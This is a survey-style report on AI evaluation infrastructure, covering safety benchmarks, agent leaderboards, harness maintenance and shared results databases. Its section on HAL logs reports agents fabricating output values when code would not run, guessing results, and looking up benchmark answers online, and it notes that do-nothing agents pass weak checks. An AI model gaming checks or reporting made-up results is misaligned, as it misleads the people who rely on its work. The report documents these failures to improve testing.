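In July 2026 the network, which has ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published advice for outside testers. *Best Practice* (2026) names Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software. It advises testers to run a small trial first, keep every prompt and reply, report uncertainty, and compare a sample of any automatic marks with human judgement. It does not require any particular benchmark or set a pass mark, and it leaves the interpretation of results to others.

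Some of the advice addresses the problem with SQuAD2.0. Testers who tune their prompts should do so on one part of a benchmark and report the score from another part that they haven't looked at. The network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. This prevents testers from fitting their prompts to the questions that count, but it makes the score less precise. If a tester uses 300 of 400 questions for tuning, the standard error on the remaining 100 is twice what it would be on all 400. The network therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions matters more.

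The advice covers only automatically scored tests. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. These are among the most important parts of a safety assessment. The network also does not say what a tester with little money should do first or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough.

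European law goes further by making some testing compulsory. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues note in *EvalCards* (2025) that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an accompanying code of practice requires these evaluations to be internally valid, to hold up outside the test, and to be reproducible. These are the right qualities to require, but they still leave room for different results. The American and British tests on SQuAD2.0 in the first joint exercise could both meet the requirements, yet their scores were nine points apart.

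The US has so far relied on voluntary guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. The international advice borrows heavily from this draft. In a companion document on statistics, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, to demonstrate better ways of calculating uncertainty. NIST has also begun to run its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that uses hidden data and starts with models that handle both images and text.

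Companies also follow standards for managing AI. In a survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, had influenced their practices, and 33% named NIST's risk management framework. MLCommons suggests that companies use the records from its tests as evidence under the ISO standard. But that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so following it does not mean that a model has reached a particular benchmark score.

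Governments have begun to agree on how to conduct a test, but not on which tests to run on a model or what result is good enough.

### What developers report

Shared tests could also lead developers to publish more about safety themselves. The best recent count of what developers disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions.

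| Disclosure about the company's main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The four companies that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, and only IBM's results could be reproduced. Wan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference between capability and risk tests: good capability scores help sell products, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company.

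The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the index changed its questions and raised the standard for some answers. The companies' responses to the researchers are better evidence that they have become less open. Of the nine companies in both editions, all prepared a report for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Among all the companies contacted, the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), although the list of companies had also changed.

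Dhar and colleagues found similar gaps when they tried to fill in a standard one-page form using models' published documents. The safety section was empty for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and held a single overall score for OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Neither model had an outside risk assessment to list. Qwen3-4B-Base is a raw model meant for further training, so its developer had less reason to test it as a finished product.

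Companies may be telling governments more than they tell the public. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Private disclosure may help regulators, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy a model.

### Do open tests raise the minimum?

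Open tests have let outsiders find out more about language models. Most of the 120 results in the HELM Safety table did not exist in 2024, and by release 1.17.0 the Stanford data covered 81 models. Anyone with access to a model can test it without the developer's agreement. Small developers can also run the same tests as large companies without first writing their own. Openness does not seem to depend on a company's size. Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google or Meta, came second and third in the transparency index, behind IBM.

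It is less clear that such tests establish a minimum level of safety. HELM Safety has no pass mark, but a buyer could decide to accept only models that score at least 0.8. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected HELM Safety scores in November 2025 and also recorded the same models' results on AIR-Bench, the test with 314 risk categories, which Stanford runs separately.

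| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench only | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All six models would pass on their HELM Safety average, but only two would pass on AIR-Bench. The models' results on HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, are nearly the same as their results on AIR-Bench. The average obscures this similarity because every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four benchmarks.

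Even a useless model can have a high average. A model that scored 0.95 on BBQ but refused every other request would get 1.0 on the three benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. If about half of XSTest's prompts are harmless, it would get roughly 0.5 there. Its average would be 0.89, higher than DeepSeek R1's or Grok-4's. A sensible minimum would therefore include a separate threshold for each benchmark, including one for answering harmless questions.

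The table also suggests that a test can remain useful as a minimum standard after it has stopped separating the best models. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and Anthropic Red Team as saturated. Saturation is a serious fault in a test meant to rank models, but careful developers are supposed to meet a minimum standard easily. In November 2025, four well-known models still often failed to refuse harmful requests on HarmBench.

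Developers can train for a known test, though, so a public minimum can become a target. Hidden prompts reduce this risk, but they don't reduce the temptation to work only on measured hazards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that automatic marking favours qualities that are "readily machine-scoreable". It is easy to mark whether a model refuses a request to build a bomb, but much harder to mark whether it gives sound advice to a distressed person over a long conversation, which neither HELM Safety nor AILuminate 1.0 tests.

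Readers can also easily mistake a passing grade for proof that a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety", but a reader who sees only "Very Good" may never see that warning. When MLCommons tested 39 models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, every one scored below its ordinary safety rating.

Nobody has to take these tests or act on the results. When the Future of Life Institute collected HELM Safety scores, Stanford had not tested two of the Chinese models the institute was looking for, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Grok-4 stayed on sale with a HarmBench score of 0.40. An open test can keep an unsafe product off the market only if a buyer, insurer or regulator refuses models that fail it.

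One alternative is to specify protections instead of scores. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that other developers use. A company can't meet such a standard just by training its model on test questions. But an outsider with a harness can see only how a model responds, so confirming the defences are in place may require the developer's cooperation.

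## The cost of testing agents (2025–2026)

Most of the benchmarks described so far grade a single reply to a single prompt. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can take actions such as searching the web, editing files or booking a flight. Testing an agent requires a more complex harness and far more computing power, and the score depends on more than the model.

### What the harness has to supply

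τ-bench, a widely used agent benchmark, consists of customer-service tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a task in which an airline customer wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The harness supplies a simulated customer, the airline's rules, a database of bookings and tools for using it. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable.

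When the conversation ends, the harness passes the agent only if the database matches the expected outcome (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Some tasks also require particular text in the agent's replies, but the wording is otherwise unrestricted.

Many agents also run code, which could damage the tester's computer or interfere with the next task. The harness therefore gives each task a sealed environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, and deletes it afterwards.

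The agent scaffold sits between the model and this environment. It gives the model a list of its tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and adds the results to the next prompt. The same model can succeed with one scaffold and fail with another, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

Long tasks are expensive because the model normally rereads the whole record of the task so far at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. Over 10 steps the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, and over 50 steps it reads 1,275,000, about 23 times as many. At September 2025 list prices, reading 1,275,000 tokens cost about $1.60 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and $19 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Discounts for recently processed text can reduce the bill.

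### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare agents under common conditions. The team includes Liang and Bommasani, who had worked on HELM. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that only two of the team's nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of its chosen models with the same scaffold.

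An agent's developer gives HAL's harness a function that takes a task and returns an answer, and a benchmark supplies the tasks and the scoring rule. The harness copies the agent and the task into a separate environment, logs every model call and its price, enforces any time limit and scores the result. It can run hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

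The HAL team tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. HELM's 2022 evaluation cost roughly half a cent per query, including the open models, so one agent attempt cost more than 300 times as much. This is mainly because HAL's attempts were longer, averaging about 115,000 tokens, while HELM's queries averaged 700.

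Costs varied widely between benchmarks. The table combines HAL's average cost per run with the number of tasks in five of them.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Average run | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses and plots scientific data | 102 | $13 | $0.13 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of published papers | 45 | $109 | $2.42 |
| AssistantBench | Answers questions that need long web searches | 33 | $120 | $3.64 |
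| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes real software problems | 50 | $326 | $6.52 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $452 | $1.51 |

The SWE-bench figure is too high because HAL's accounts for one of the scaffolds ignored discounts for repeated text. The Online Mind2Web figure would have been higher if it had included Claude Opus 4.1, which the team estimated would cost about $20,000 to run on that benchmark.

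Some agent tests cost much more. Hugging Face estimates that running one agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a language model to grade the work. OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also offers a version that skips running the code and costs less than half as much.

Spending more on reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared models at lower and higher reasoning settings, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. They call this surprising, but with single runs on small benchmarks, about half the comparisons would go that way if the setting made no difference. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help than that it did harm.

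### How much the scaffold matters

On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. The agents differed in both model and scaffold. HAL's other results help to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SeeAct | 42% | $171 |
| GPT-5 | Browser-Use | 32% | $736 |
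| Claude Sonnet 4 | SeeAct | 37% | $246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Browser-Use | 40% | $1,577 |

With SeeAct, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 1.4 times as much as GPT-5. Switching Claude to Browser-Use multiplied its cost by another 6.4, so the scaffold accounts for most of the ninefold difference between Claude with Browser-Use and GPT-5 with SeeAct. On 300 tasks, the three points Claude gained from the switch could easily be chance, though the ten points GPT-5 lost probably reflect a real difference.

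Scaffolds built for one kind of work usually beat general-purpose ones. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 solved 12% of the problems with HAL's general scaffold and 46% with SWE-Agent, which is designed for editing code. SWE-Agent did better with 11 of the 12 model settings tested.

A scaffold that helps one model may hurt another. Batzner and colleagues compared HAL's results on CORE-Bench Hard with two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code was cheaper with both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, but it raised accuracy substantially for one model and lowered it for the other. A leaderboard that tests every model with one scaffold therefore has the same problem as HELM's single prompt format, and more money is involved.

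### What the logs revealed

HAL records every step, and the team searched these records with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read each one and flag specified kinds of behaviour. The main analysis covered 1,634 attempts on three benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. People who checked samples of the flags agreed with at least 87% of them, but they did not measure how much the tool missed.

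In 40% to 56% of failed attempts, depending on the benchmark, the agent ran into a fault in the test set-up, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. Agents could also exceed a provider's request limit and fail silently, and the harness then marked the answer wrong.

Sometimes the model itself changed. The hosting company Together AI replaced the DeepSeek R1 model behind its service with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch are not comparable.

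The logs also showed that a pass rate counts minor and serious failures the same way. A web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details. In τ-bench's simulated airline, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.

That agent used a scaffold from τ-bench's official code. Its prompt was supposed to contain solved practice examples, but in the log analysis the team found that some were real test tasks. Someone who saw only the final scores would probably not have noticed. The team had already spent $1,000 on evaluations with this scaffold and had to discard the results.

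### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass because the check is too weak. In the refund example, the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass too. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that output all the data passed 40% and 9.6%, respectively, because its replies also contained some of the required text.

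Repeating the test does not expose this fault, since an agent that does nothing scores 38% every time. A simple remedy is to publish the do-nothing score beside the others. On Princeton University's *HAL* website, the best agents scored 56% on the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, which is only 29 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

Some agents took shortcuts. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent is supposed to run a paper's code and report the results. One agent using DeepSeek V3 could not get the code to work, so it wrote made-up values to a file. Another, using OpenAI's o4-mini, guessed results from what it already knew. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but do not report how often it happened, so it is unclear how much the shortcuts raised the scores.

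They count eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online, about 2% of the roughly 400 attempts implied by 12 runs of 33 tasks. In at least two of these cases the agent did not use the answer it found, so not all eight were false passes.

Tests can also score agents too low. Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard by automatic marking and 95.5% after people marked the answers by hand. Princeton University then declared the benchmark solved.

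### Why repeats are expensive and savings small

HAL's team ran most configurations only once because repeats cost too much. One run shows how often an agent succeeds on average, but a company that lets an agent handle refunds also needs to know whether it will succeed every time. Hugging Face cites τ-bench results in which the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight tries. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. It was higher because agents do some tasks reliably and fail others repeatedly.

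Running HAL's whole evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. This would measure consistency, but it would improve the average score less than one might expect. If σ_b² is the variance in success rates between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between tries at the same task, the standard error with n tasks and k tries is

SE = √((σ_b² + σ_w²/k)/n)

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and the agent has an 80% chance of success on half of them and 20% on the rest. Then the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is 0.09 and the average variance within a task (σ_w²) is 0.16. One try per task gives a standard error of 7.1 points, and eight tries reduce it to 4.7. Spending the same money on one try at each of 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5, but somebody would have to write and check another 350 tasks.

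The methods that shortened static suites 100- or 200-fold work less well on agent benchmarks. Hugging Face describes one that keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while roughly preserving the ranking. Many agent benchmarks have only a few dozen tasks, so there is less to remove, and each remaining task still takes a long and unpredictable series of steps. Even with a 3.5-fold saving, running HAL eight times would cost about $91,000, more than twice the original bill.

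A narrow test can be much cheaper. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open models on four data-science competitions with small data tables and time limits of 4 to 20 minutes. Each model had five successful runs at every setting, and the full suite cost around $10 to run. The main scores are medians of successful runs, so an agent's failures to submit a valid answer show up only in the separate success rates.

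HAL had stopped adding new models by April 2026, and according to its website the team is now concentrating on measuring reliability. In that work, Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 measures of qualities such as consistency and safety. According to Hugging Face, they found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. In mid-November 2026 the site still had the notice about the pause and the same total of 26,597 attempts as in April, so the leaderboard had apparently not resumed. The team has not given cost as the reason for the pause, although reliability tests need the repeated runs that it could not afford in 2025.

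### Harbor and its 82 tasks

More than 200 agent benchmarks have appeared since 2024, many with their own software. Harbor, a harness first developed for the benchmark Terminal-Bench, offers a common format for running them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters that convert other benchmarks to this format. In this format, every task has an instruction for the agent, an environment, tests that check the result and a reference solution.

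By May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Like the EleutherAI harness, it doesn't require separate software for every pairing, so it needs about 100 pieces of software instead of at least 1,760. The team checked the adapters that convert benchmarks by running the same agent several times on both the original benchmark and the converted version, and reviewers examined the code.

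Shi and colleagues then ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which works with any model, and the model developer's own (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google). The roughly 318,000 attempts cost more than $300,000.

The choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold. This seems to conflict with HAL's results, but the ratio depends on which models and scaffolds were tested. The models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four scaffolds were capable general-purpose tools. A wider range of scaffolds would probably have shown a larger effect on scores.

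To make a cheaper test, the team selected Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks.

| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 6,627 |
| Three leading models passed at most a third of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| A language model judged the task sound and truly difficult | 307 |
| Human reviewers agreed | more than 110 |
| A panel chose a varied set | 100 |
| Senior reviewers repaired or removed faulty tasks | 82 |

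The human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One software task required exact log messages that its instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. On four tasks from another benchmark, Harbor's adapter never triggered the events the checking software was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. A low score on a hard agent benchmark may therefore partly reflect tasks that nobody could pass.

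The team then tested nine models on the final set, again with two scaffolds. Of these, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been in the larger evaluation. Claude Code was the second scaffold for the models that Harbor reached through an outside service, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Developer's scaffold or Claude Code | Cost | Terminus-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | $178 | 19.5% | $155 |
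| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | $269 | 15.9% | $293 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% | $74 | 11.0% | $89 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8.5% | $205 | 9.8% | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.1% | $191 | 8.5% | $33 |

GPT-5.5 led with either scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.8 on Claude Code scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on Terminus-2. Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for viewing images or browsing the web, which partly explains why the three strongest models scored lower with it. For GLM and Kimi, accuracy differed by only one or two tasks between scaffolds, but Claude Code cost four to six times as much, partly because those models got fewer discounts for repeated text.

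The 18 runs cost about $2,100 in total, so many research groups can afford to repeat the test for each new model. However, each agent tried each task only once, and GPT-5.5's best score of 28% has a standard error of about 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro is at a disadvantage because it was one of the three models whose failures determined which tasks counted as hard.

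## Who maintains the shared tools and stores the results (2026)

Stanford put HELM into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after publishing HELM's first results. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers now maintain the code when they have time. The software and leaderboards remain available, but the software will get no new features and the leaderboards will get no new evaluations.

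HELM Safety therefore has no official scores for models released since then. The volunteers still accept code for notable new models and tests, so outsiders can run HELM on a new model, but they have to pay for the run and publish the result somewhere else.

Existing tests may also stop working. Many depend on companies' APIs, which can change in ways that HELM's code does not handle, and companies withdraw old models. Stanford CRFM advises users to check that a test still works before relying on it.

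Stanford gives no general reason for the decision, saying only that the maintainers can no longer support research collaborations "due to the lack of bandwidth". The project was active until shortly before the decision. Stanford CRFM added an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025, and the package page for Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026) gives a release date of 30 April 2026.

The policy refers users who need active support to other open frameworks. Inspect and EleutherAI's harness, which had a new release on 11 May 2026, are obvious candidates. But different harnesses can give the same model different scores, so a user who switches cannot simply add new results to HELM's old tables.

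### What goes wrong with a harness

Zhao and colleagues studied upkeep through the reports users file on GitHub, including bugs, questions and feature requests. They collected 19,638 reports from 57 harnesses, each with at least 500 stars and some activity in the past year. Two researchers classified 377 of the reports by hand, and a language model classified the rest. On the hand-classified sample, the model's labels matched the researchers' 94% of the time for where in the process a problem arose, and 89% of the time for its cause. The researchers had adjusted the model's instructions until it matched those labels well, so it may have been less accurate on the other reports.

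Of the reports, 16,560 concerned running evaluations, and 41.4% of those arose in the harness's connections to models, datasets and the judges that score replies. Nearly half of the problems with preparing a model involved remote APIs, with causes such as failed logins and request limits. About three quarters of the problems with preparing test questions involved loading benchmark data. One dataset used by the EleutherAI harness became unavailable when the dataset's settings on Hugging Face changed, even though the harness itself had not changed.

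About 60% of the reports at this stage were about missing features or poor documentation, so the 41.4% is not a rate of breakdowns. The table gives the five most common causes across all stages.

| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| No proper check for invalid data or settings | 17.2% |
| Error in the scoring or averaging code | 8.3% |
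| Change or outage in outside software or services | 7.6% |

Maintenance mode therefore rules out new features, which users request most often, but still allows repairs. Repairs may matter more, because a wrong score can do more harm than a missing feature. Zhao and colleagues counted reports without weighing how serious they were, and users are less likely to report a wrong score because the software seems to be working. A bug in the EleutherAI harness once gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect scores on a set of summarising tasks, and was discovered only when a user compared the scores with published results.

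Most harnesses do little to help users spot such errors. Only 13 of the 57 quantify uncertainty, and only five can warn users that a score has dropped since the last run.

### Who pays for upkeep

Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. Nobody has enough reason to maintain it alone either. Suppose a harness costs $200,000 a year to maintain and saves each of 400 organisations $2,000. Together they save $800,000, four times the cost. But an organisation that paid the whole bill would lose $198,000, and one that paid nothing would still get the software.

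University projects such as HELM depend partly on grants. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* lists a $250,000 grant in April 2023 for one additional HELM engineer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended the grant, which was more than six times the API charges for HELM's original evaluation. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $2,937,000 that Stanford received in July 2024 to develop a new benchmark for hacking skills, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*.

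The grant for the new benchmark was almost 12 times as large as the grant for the engineer. Two grants don't establish a general pattern, and a new benchmark requires research as well as programming. But researchers can publish papers about new benchmarks and rarely publish any about repairing API connections, so universities may find it easier to start such projects than to maintain them.

The British government pays for Inspect through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute needs testing software for its own work, so it has a reason to maintain Inspect even if nobody else helps. Other users benefit, but they depend on the institute's budget and priorities.

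Companies also maintain tools they need. NVIDIA publishes its own package of HELM, with added software that sets up a test, runs it and formats the results. This could keep parts of HELM working longer. But if a company makes repairs only in its own package, the two versions could start to give different scores. A company can also change its plans, as Hugging Face did when it closed the Open LLM Leaderboard.

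The EleutherAI harness has the widest group of contributors. Linux Foundation's *Language Model Evaluation Tools* lists 2,250 people and 403 organisations for it, compared with 1,701 and 279 for OpenAI's Evals software. Ecosyste.ms' *helm* lists 128 code contributors for HELM, 32 of them with academic email addresses, but the two sites may count contributors differently. A wide base makes a project less dependent on any one grant, but someone still has to review all the contributions. The Linux Foundation's $8.3 million valuation of the EleutherAI software does not represent funding for that work.

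### Sharing results instead of rerunning tests

Every Eval Ever, a public database with a standard format for test results, is meant to let groups use results from tests that others have already run. The EvalEval Coalition launched it in February 2026. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

A record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* identifies the model, the tester, the source of the result and the software used. One record covers a test of Grok 2 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. It lists Arcadia Impact as an independent tester and Inspect 0.3.87 as the software, and gives an accuracy of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also specifies that higher is better, which is useful because a score of 0.31 would be fairly good on a test that measures toxicity but poor on one that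 counts working programs.

The unrounded accuracy equals 1/26, so the model may have completed one task out of 26. If so, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 1% to 19%. A reader needs the number of tasks to calculate this interval, but that field is optional in a record. Settings such as the maximum reply length and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, are also optional. A record can also link to a file with every prompt, reply and mark. Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory so that contributors could add older results with missing details.

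Converters for HELM, Inspect and the EleutherAI harness save contributors from filling in records by hand, and other converters copy results from public leaderboards. HELM spreads the details of a run over several files, so its converter takes the model's name from one, the prompts and replies from another and the scores from a third. For the EleutherAI harness, item-level results are available only if the tester saved them.

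Conversion can also introduce errors. When an answer from the EleutherAI harness has no numerical score, the converter gives it a zero and labels it incorrect. Someone who reuses the data could then mistake a missing score for a wrong answer.

By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These totals overstate its variety. The database lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as separate models, and it also counts "Human" as a model. IBM Research acknowledges in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that merges different names for the same model or benchmark. The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it also draws on fewer results, about 102,000.

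### What it would cost to repeat the runs

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They assume that each result required 1,000 questions, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. In two of their three estimates, a second model judges the replies, which increases the number of tokens by 60%.

| Assumption | Cost per result | Cost of 230,000 results |
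|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no judge | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| Mid-priced model with a judge | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| Expensive model with a judge | $1.60 | $368,000 |

In the middle row, 160,000 input tokens at $3 per million cost $0.48, and 32,000 output tokens at $15 per million cost another $0.48.

The highest estimate is about 90 times the lowest, so the total depends mostly on which models are assumed. Batzner and colleagues consider the lowest figure unrealistic and the others conservative, because they leave out repeated runs and long agent tasks. Their prompts are also short, at 120 tokens, compared with an average of about 700 for HELM's queries in 2022. On the other hand, the total could be lower because multiple-choice tests need no judge and one run can produce several results. Hundreds of thousands of dollars is a plausible but rough estimate of the total.

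Users also save less than that amount, because nobody would want to reproduce all 230,000 results, and a stored result replaces a new run only if the user can tell how the tester obtained it.

### How much a stored result can replace

Much of that information is missing. More than 98% of the results omit the platform that served the model or list it as unknown, although the rerun of HELM results suggested that the platform can affect a model's score.

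About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often leave out the platform. This can explain only part of the gap, because even if every alphaXiv result lacked a platform, about 96% of the others would have to lack one too to account for the total. The gap matters less when testers ran a model on their own computers, because the record has a separate field for the local software.

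Batzner and colleagues also calculated how often each field is filled in when all 31 source formats count equally, so that alphaXiv doesn't dominate.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of questions | 30% |
| Serving platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |

An outsider can therefore usually find each model's score and its source. In most cases, this information is enough to find the original report, but not to repeat the test or calculate a margin of error.

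Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the 50,461 results they checked lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests they required only the temperature and the maximum reply length, so even a result that includes both may not be fully reproducible. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' included none. A setting missing from the database may still appear in the original report, so its absence doesn't prove that the developer kept it secret.

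Outsiders could also use stored results to check a developer's claim against someone else's figure. But only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They applied that threshold regardless of test length, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

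Records that include the individual replies are much more useful, because outsiders can rescore or reanalyse them without paying for a new run. They can reuse HELM's published results this way, although the project has stopped adding new ones. Testing a new model, or asking an old one new questions, still requires a new run.

The database's automatic checks look for missing files, wrong formats and likely duplicates, but they don't establish that a score is correct. When two results conflict, the maintainers keep both, including the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B. According to the EvalEval Coalition, organisations can get a "verified" mark by submitting results through their own Hugging Face account. The mark is useful for confirming who submitted a result, but a reader could easily think it means someone had checked the score.

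The format also has gaps. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer asks how to record a system that passes work between several models, and the reply is that support will come later.

### Making the records readable

Earlier reporting formats each covered part of an evaluation. For example, model cards describe a model, and BenchmarkCards describe a test. Evaluation Cards combine information about the model, the benchmark and the run. They also warn about missing settings, thin documentation, results from a single source and scores that may not be comparable, but they don't assign grades. For policymakers and other general readers, the cards describe a missing prompt setting in plain language, saying that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

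The cards also show exactly what a score refers to. GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for instance, is actually its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a shorter version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work on evaluation, AI engineering or policy, and those who commented on the cards generally liked them. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards help people make better decisions.

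Hugging Face's Community Evals stores results alongside the models. Benchmark creators describe their test in a file based on Inspect's format, and the website collects scores from the models' pages and keeps a history of changes, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Contributors to Every Eval Ever can also send their results to Community Evals, with a link back to the full record.

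*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that describes a test in enough detail for an AI agent to write new code for it, so a benchmark could still be run without its original harness. In a simplified example for MMLU, one file specifies the questions, the allowed answers (A to D) and the metric (accuracy). A separate file gives a model and its results.

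They tried the format on five benchmark papers and report that agents could build working tests from the descriptions. Five papers are enough to show the idea is feasible, but too few to show that it works for most benchmarks. The three programs that gave different MMLU scores for LLaMA could all have met the simplified description. For newly written code to produce comparable scores, the file would also have to specify the exact prompt and how to choose the model's answer.

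## What an audit costs and what a harness saves (2026)

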